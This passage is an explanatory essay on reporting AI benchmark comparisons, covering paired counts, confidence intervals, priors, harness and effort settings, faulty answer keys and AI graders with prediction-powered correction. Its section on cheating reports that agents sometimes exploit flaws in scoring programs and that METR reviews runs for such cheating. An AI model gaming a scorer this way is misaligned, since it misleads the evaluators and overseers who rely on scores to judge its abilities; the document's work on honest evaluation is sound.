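Here is a full report for the comparison on 50 questions, assuming that the developer tested only one version of the new model:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim | Accuracy on new questions of the same kind |
| Test | 50 independent questions, one run per model, same settings |
| Marking | Fixed answer key, checked before the test |
| Old model | 30 of 50, or 60% (95% Wilson interval 46% to 72%) |
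| New model | 36 of 50, or 72% (58% to 83%) |
| Paired results | Both right 27, only new 9, only old 3, neither 11 |
| Raw gain | 12 points (95% Bonett-Price interval −2 to 25) |
| p-value | 0.09 (mid-p McNemar test, chosen in advance) |
| Minimum detectable effect | 19 points with 80% power |
| Selection | One version and one prompt tried, no other benchmarks run |
| Prior for the gain | Normal, mean 2 points, standard deviation 3, from earlier updates |
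| Shrunken gain | 3.7 points (95% credible interval −2 to 9) |

A developer with room for only one line should report the four paired counts. These counts are enough to calculate both scores, the raw gain, its standard error, the p-value, the correlation between the models and the minimum detectable effect. A reader who rejects the prior can also replace it and recalculate the shrunken gain.

The developer must disclose discarded versions separately because the paired counts don't include them. The selection line should cover checkpoints, prompts, effort settings and repeated runs, as well as benchmarks the developer ran but left out of the announcement.

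A file with every model's result on every question would be better still. Outsiders could then compare the new model with a third one, account for related questions, or apply the resampling correction for the highest score. Developers can keep a test private by listing question numbers instead of the questions.

### How the headline should change

A developer might announce these results as "12 points more accurate", or even as a 20% improvement, since 36 is 20% more than 30. Both are correct descriptions of the 50 answers, but readers will take them as claims about the model. A better announcement would be:

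"The new model answered 36 of 50 questions correctly, against 30 for the old one. The gain of 12 percentage points has a 95% interval from −2 to 25, so this test does not establish an improvement. Allowing for the size of our earlier gains, our best estimate of the true gain is about 4 points."

The announcement should not call the models tied, because the data are compatible with a large gain. A weakness of evalstats is that it groups models it can't separate statistically and calls them "tied" in its summary, which readers could easily take to mean that the models are equally good.

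With 500 questions and the same success rates, the interval would run from 8 to 16 points. The developer could then claim an improvement, though with the same prior the estimated improvement would still be closer to 9 points than 12.

### When the test setup matters more

A sceptic could object that sampling error is often the smaller problem. Developers make many choices when they test a model, and some of them change the score far more than which questions happened to be sampled. An interval that doesn't account for these choices may give readers false confidence.

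GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this objection. The model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in OpenAI's. The 37-point gap comes from the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. For comparison, a score of 62.7% on a 50-question test would have a standard error of 6.8 points.

OpenAI listed only the 99.9% score in its table, beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, it explained that the harness changed two settings to better match real-world use, not specifically to target ARC-AGI-3. Reporting the higher score is fair because customers may use the model with those settings, but a comparison with other models requires the standard setup, where Astra leads Opus 5 by about 32 points instead of 70. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* passed on a warning that differences in setup,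 such as persistent memory, can change the results.

Less obvious settings can also affect scores. Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 11.5% on the programming test FrontierCode Diamond at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort, according to Digital Applied. On two other FrontierCode tests, OpenAI gave Astra additional instructions about clean code and unnecessary test files. Astra scored within half a point of Fable 5 on both, so even a small effect from the instructions could determine which model came first.

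Developers should report the score under each important setup, with a separate interval for each, rather than include choices such as the harness in a single confidence interval. The harness isn't a random draw from a population of harnesses, and an interval from 60% to 100% would hide the fact that each setup gives a fairly definite result.

### Cheating and faulty questions

Agents sometimes cheat on a task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually runs a model six times on each task and uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the runs for suspected cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

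These decisions can determine the result. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of about two in each direction. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and only the lowest estimate is below that limit.

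Developers should report the number of cheated attempts and the result under each way of scoring them, because none is neutral. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure gives the model no credit for a task it might have been able to solve honestly. Leaving out cheated attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on similar ones, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. Counting them as successes measures something other than the intended skill. In the running example, if two of the new model's nine wins were cheated, counting them as failures would reduce the gain from 12 to 8 points.

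Faulty questions cause a different error. If a share f of the questions has an answer key that rejects correct answers, then

expected score = (1 − f) × true accuracy

If 10% of a benchmark's questions reject correct answers, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 72% on average. Adding more questions of the same quality would narrow the interval around the wrong value. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. FrontierMath needed corrections to 42% of its problems, although some of those errors may not have affected the scores.

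These faults partly cancel out when two models answer the same questions. If 10% of the questions are faulty, a true gain of 12 points would appear as 10.8, and that 1.2-point error is small compared with a standard error of 6.7. The faults don't cancel out if one model has learned the answers that the faulty tests expect, which is a real risk with public benchmarks. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench problems in training.

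Some measures are more sensitive to faulty questions than accuracy is. Researchers at Princeton University describe grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that made agents look overconfident when they confidently solved a task but were marked wrong. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, the agents' ability to predict their own success improved in almost every case.

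### AI graders and human labels

Developers often use a language model to grade essays, conversations and other open-ended answers. AI graders can give higher scores to long answers, confident answers or answers from their own model. OpenAI, for example, used its GPT-5.4 to grade both its models and Anthropic's on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. Astra scored 63.4% and the best Claude model 60.9%. A slight bias toward answers from OpenAI models could produce a gap of that size, though nothing on the release page shows that GPT-5.4 has this bias.

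Researchers commonly compare the AI grader with people on a sample of answers, report high agreement, and then analyse the AI's marks as if people had given them. Arawjo shows in simulations that this can raise the risk of false positives. On scores from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. For right-or-wrong marks, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

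A consistent grader adds little random noise, so a small systematic preference for one model's answers looks like a real difference between the models. Noise from an erratic grader is more likely to hide that preference.

The remedy is to have people mark a random sample of the answers and use their marks to correct the AI's. The method is called prediction-powered inference. For an average score it can be written as

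corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (AI average on all answers − AI average on the sample)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the AI's marks predict the human ones well. Suppose an AI grader passes 70% of 500 answers. People mark a random 50 of these and pass 64%, while the AI passes 72% of the same 50. With λ = 1, the corrected score is 64 + (70 − 72) = 62%. The AI's pass rate on the sample was 8 points higher than the human one, so the correction subtracts 8 points from the AI's overall score.

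The AI's marks still add information. If ρ is the correlation between AI and human marks, the corrected score is about as precise as one from this many human labels alone:

effective labels = human labels / ( 1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all answers) )

With 50 labels, 500 answers and ρ² = 0.4, this gives 78 effective labels. Arawjo considers an AI grader worthwhile when ρ² is about 0.4 or higher, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The method also requires a random sample, because people who label only the easiest or most interesting answers will measure the wrong bias.

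On a very small test, an AI grader saves little human labeling. If people label 25 of 50 answers and ρ² is 0.4, the result is about as precise as one from 31 human labels. The developer would do better to have people label all 50. Evalstats requires at least 15 human labels and 50 AI-labeled answers before it applies the correction.

### Why small tests still need intervals

How much the objection matters depends on the size of the test. Suppose an AI grader favours the new model by 3 points, and the standard error of the gain is 6.7 points with 50 questions. The typical total error combines the two:

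total error = √( standard error² + bias² )

With 50 questions, the total error is √(6.7² + 3²) = 7.3 points, and nearly all of it is sampling error. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.67 points and the total error to 3.1 points, which is almost entirely bias. Two equally good models would then appear to differ by about 4.5 standard errors, so the false gain would almost certainly be statistically significant.

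Sampling error is therefore too large to leave out for most differences on tests with tens of questions, even if it isn't the only error. The harness effect on ARC-AGI-3 is an exception because it is so large. A developer who reports an interval should say that it covers only chance variation in questions and answers. The NIST draft similarly warns that the analysis may not account for changes in prompt format or the test environment, a warning Princeton University endorses.

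### Costs and false precision

Most of the report for the running example takes little extra work. The developer already has every answer from both models and can calculate the intervals in seconds. Writing down the prior and the number of versions takes longer, but mainly requires good records.

Checking the other sources of error takes more time and money. Repeated runs of long agent tasks can cost thousands of dollars, and METR typically spends at least one to two weeks on an evaluation with about 1,000 runs, partly because people have to review suspected cheating. Testing competitors' models in the same harness is a further expense. Publishing full transcripts could also reveal private test questions or, in a safety test, dangerous instructions. It makes sense to require the counts for every published score, and the more expensive checks only when a headline claim or a safety decision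 depends on the result.

Reporting an interval also has a commercial cost. A developer who announces "12 points, interval −2 to 25" may look worse than a rival who announces only "12 points". Shared rules would reduce this disadvantage, which is a good argument for official guidance, though voluntary guidance would have a limited effect.

Reporting more detail can create false precision. The decimals in an interval from −2.2 to 25.3 points are not meaningful when another reasonable method moves the lower limit by about a point. Whole points are enough for a test with 50 questions. The shrunken gain of 3.7 points needs even more caution because it depends heavily on the prior. A developer without a good record of earlier updates should therefore give estimates under several priors.
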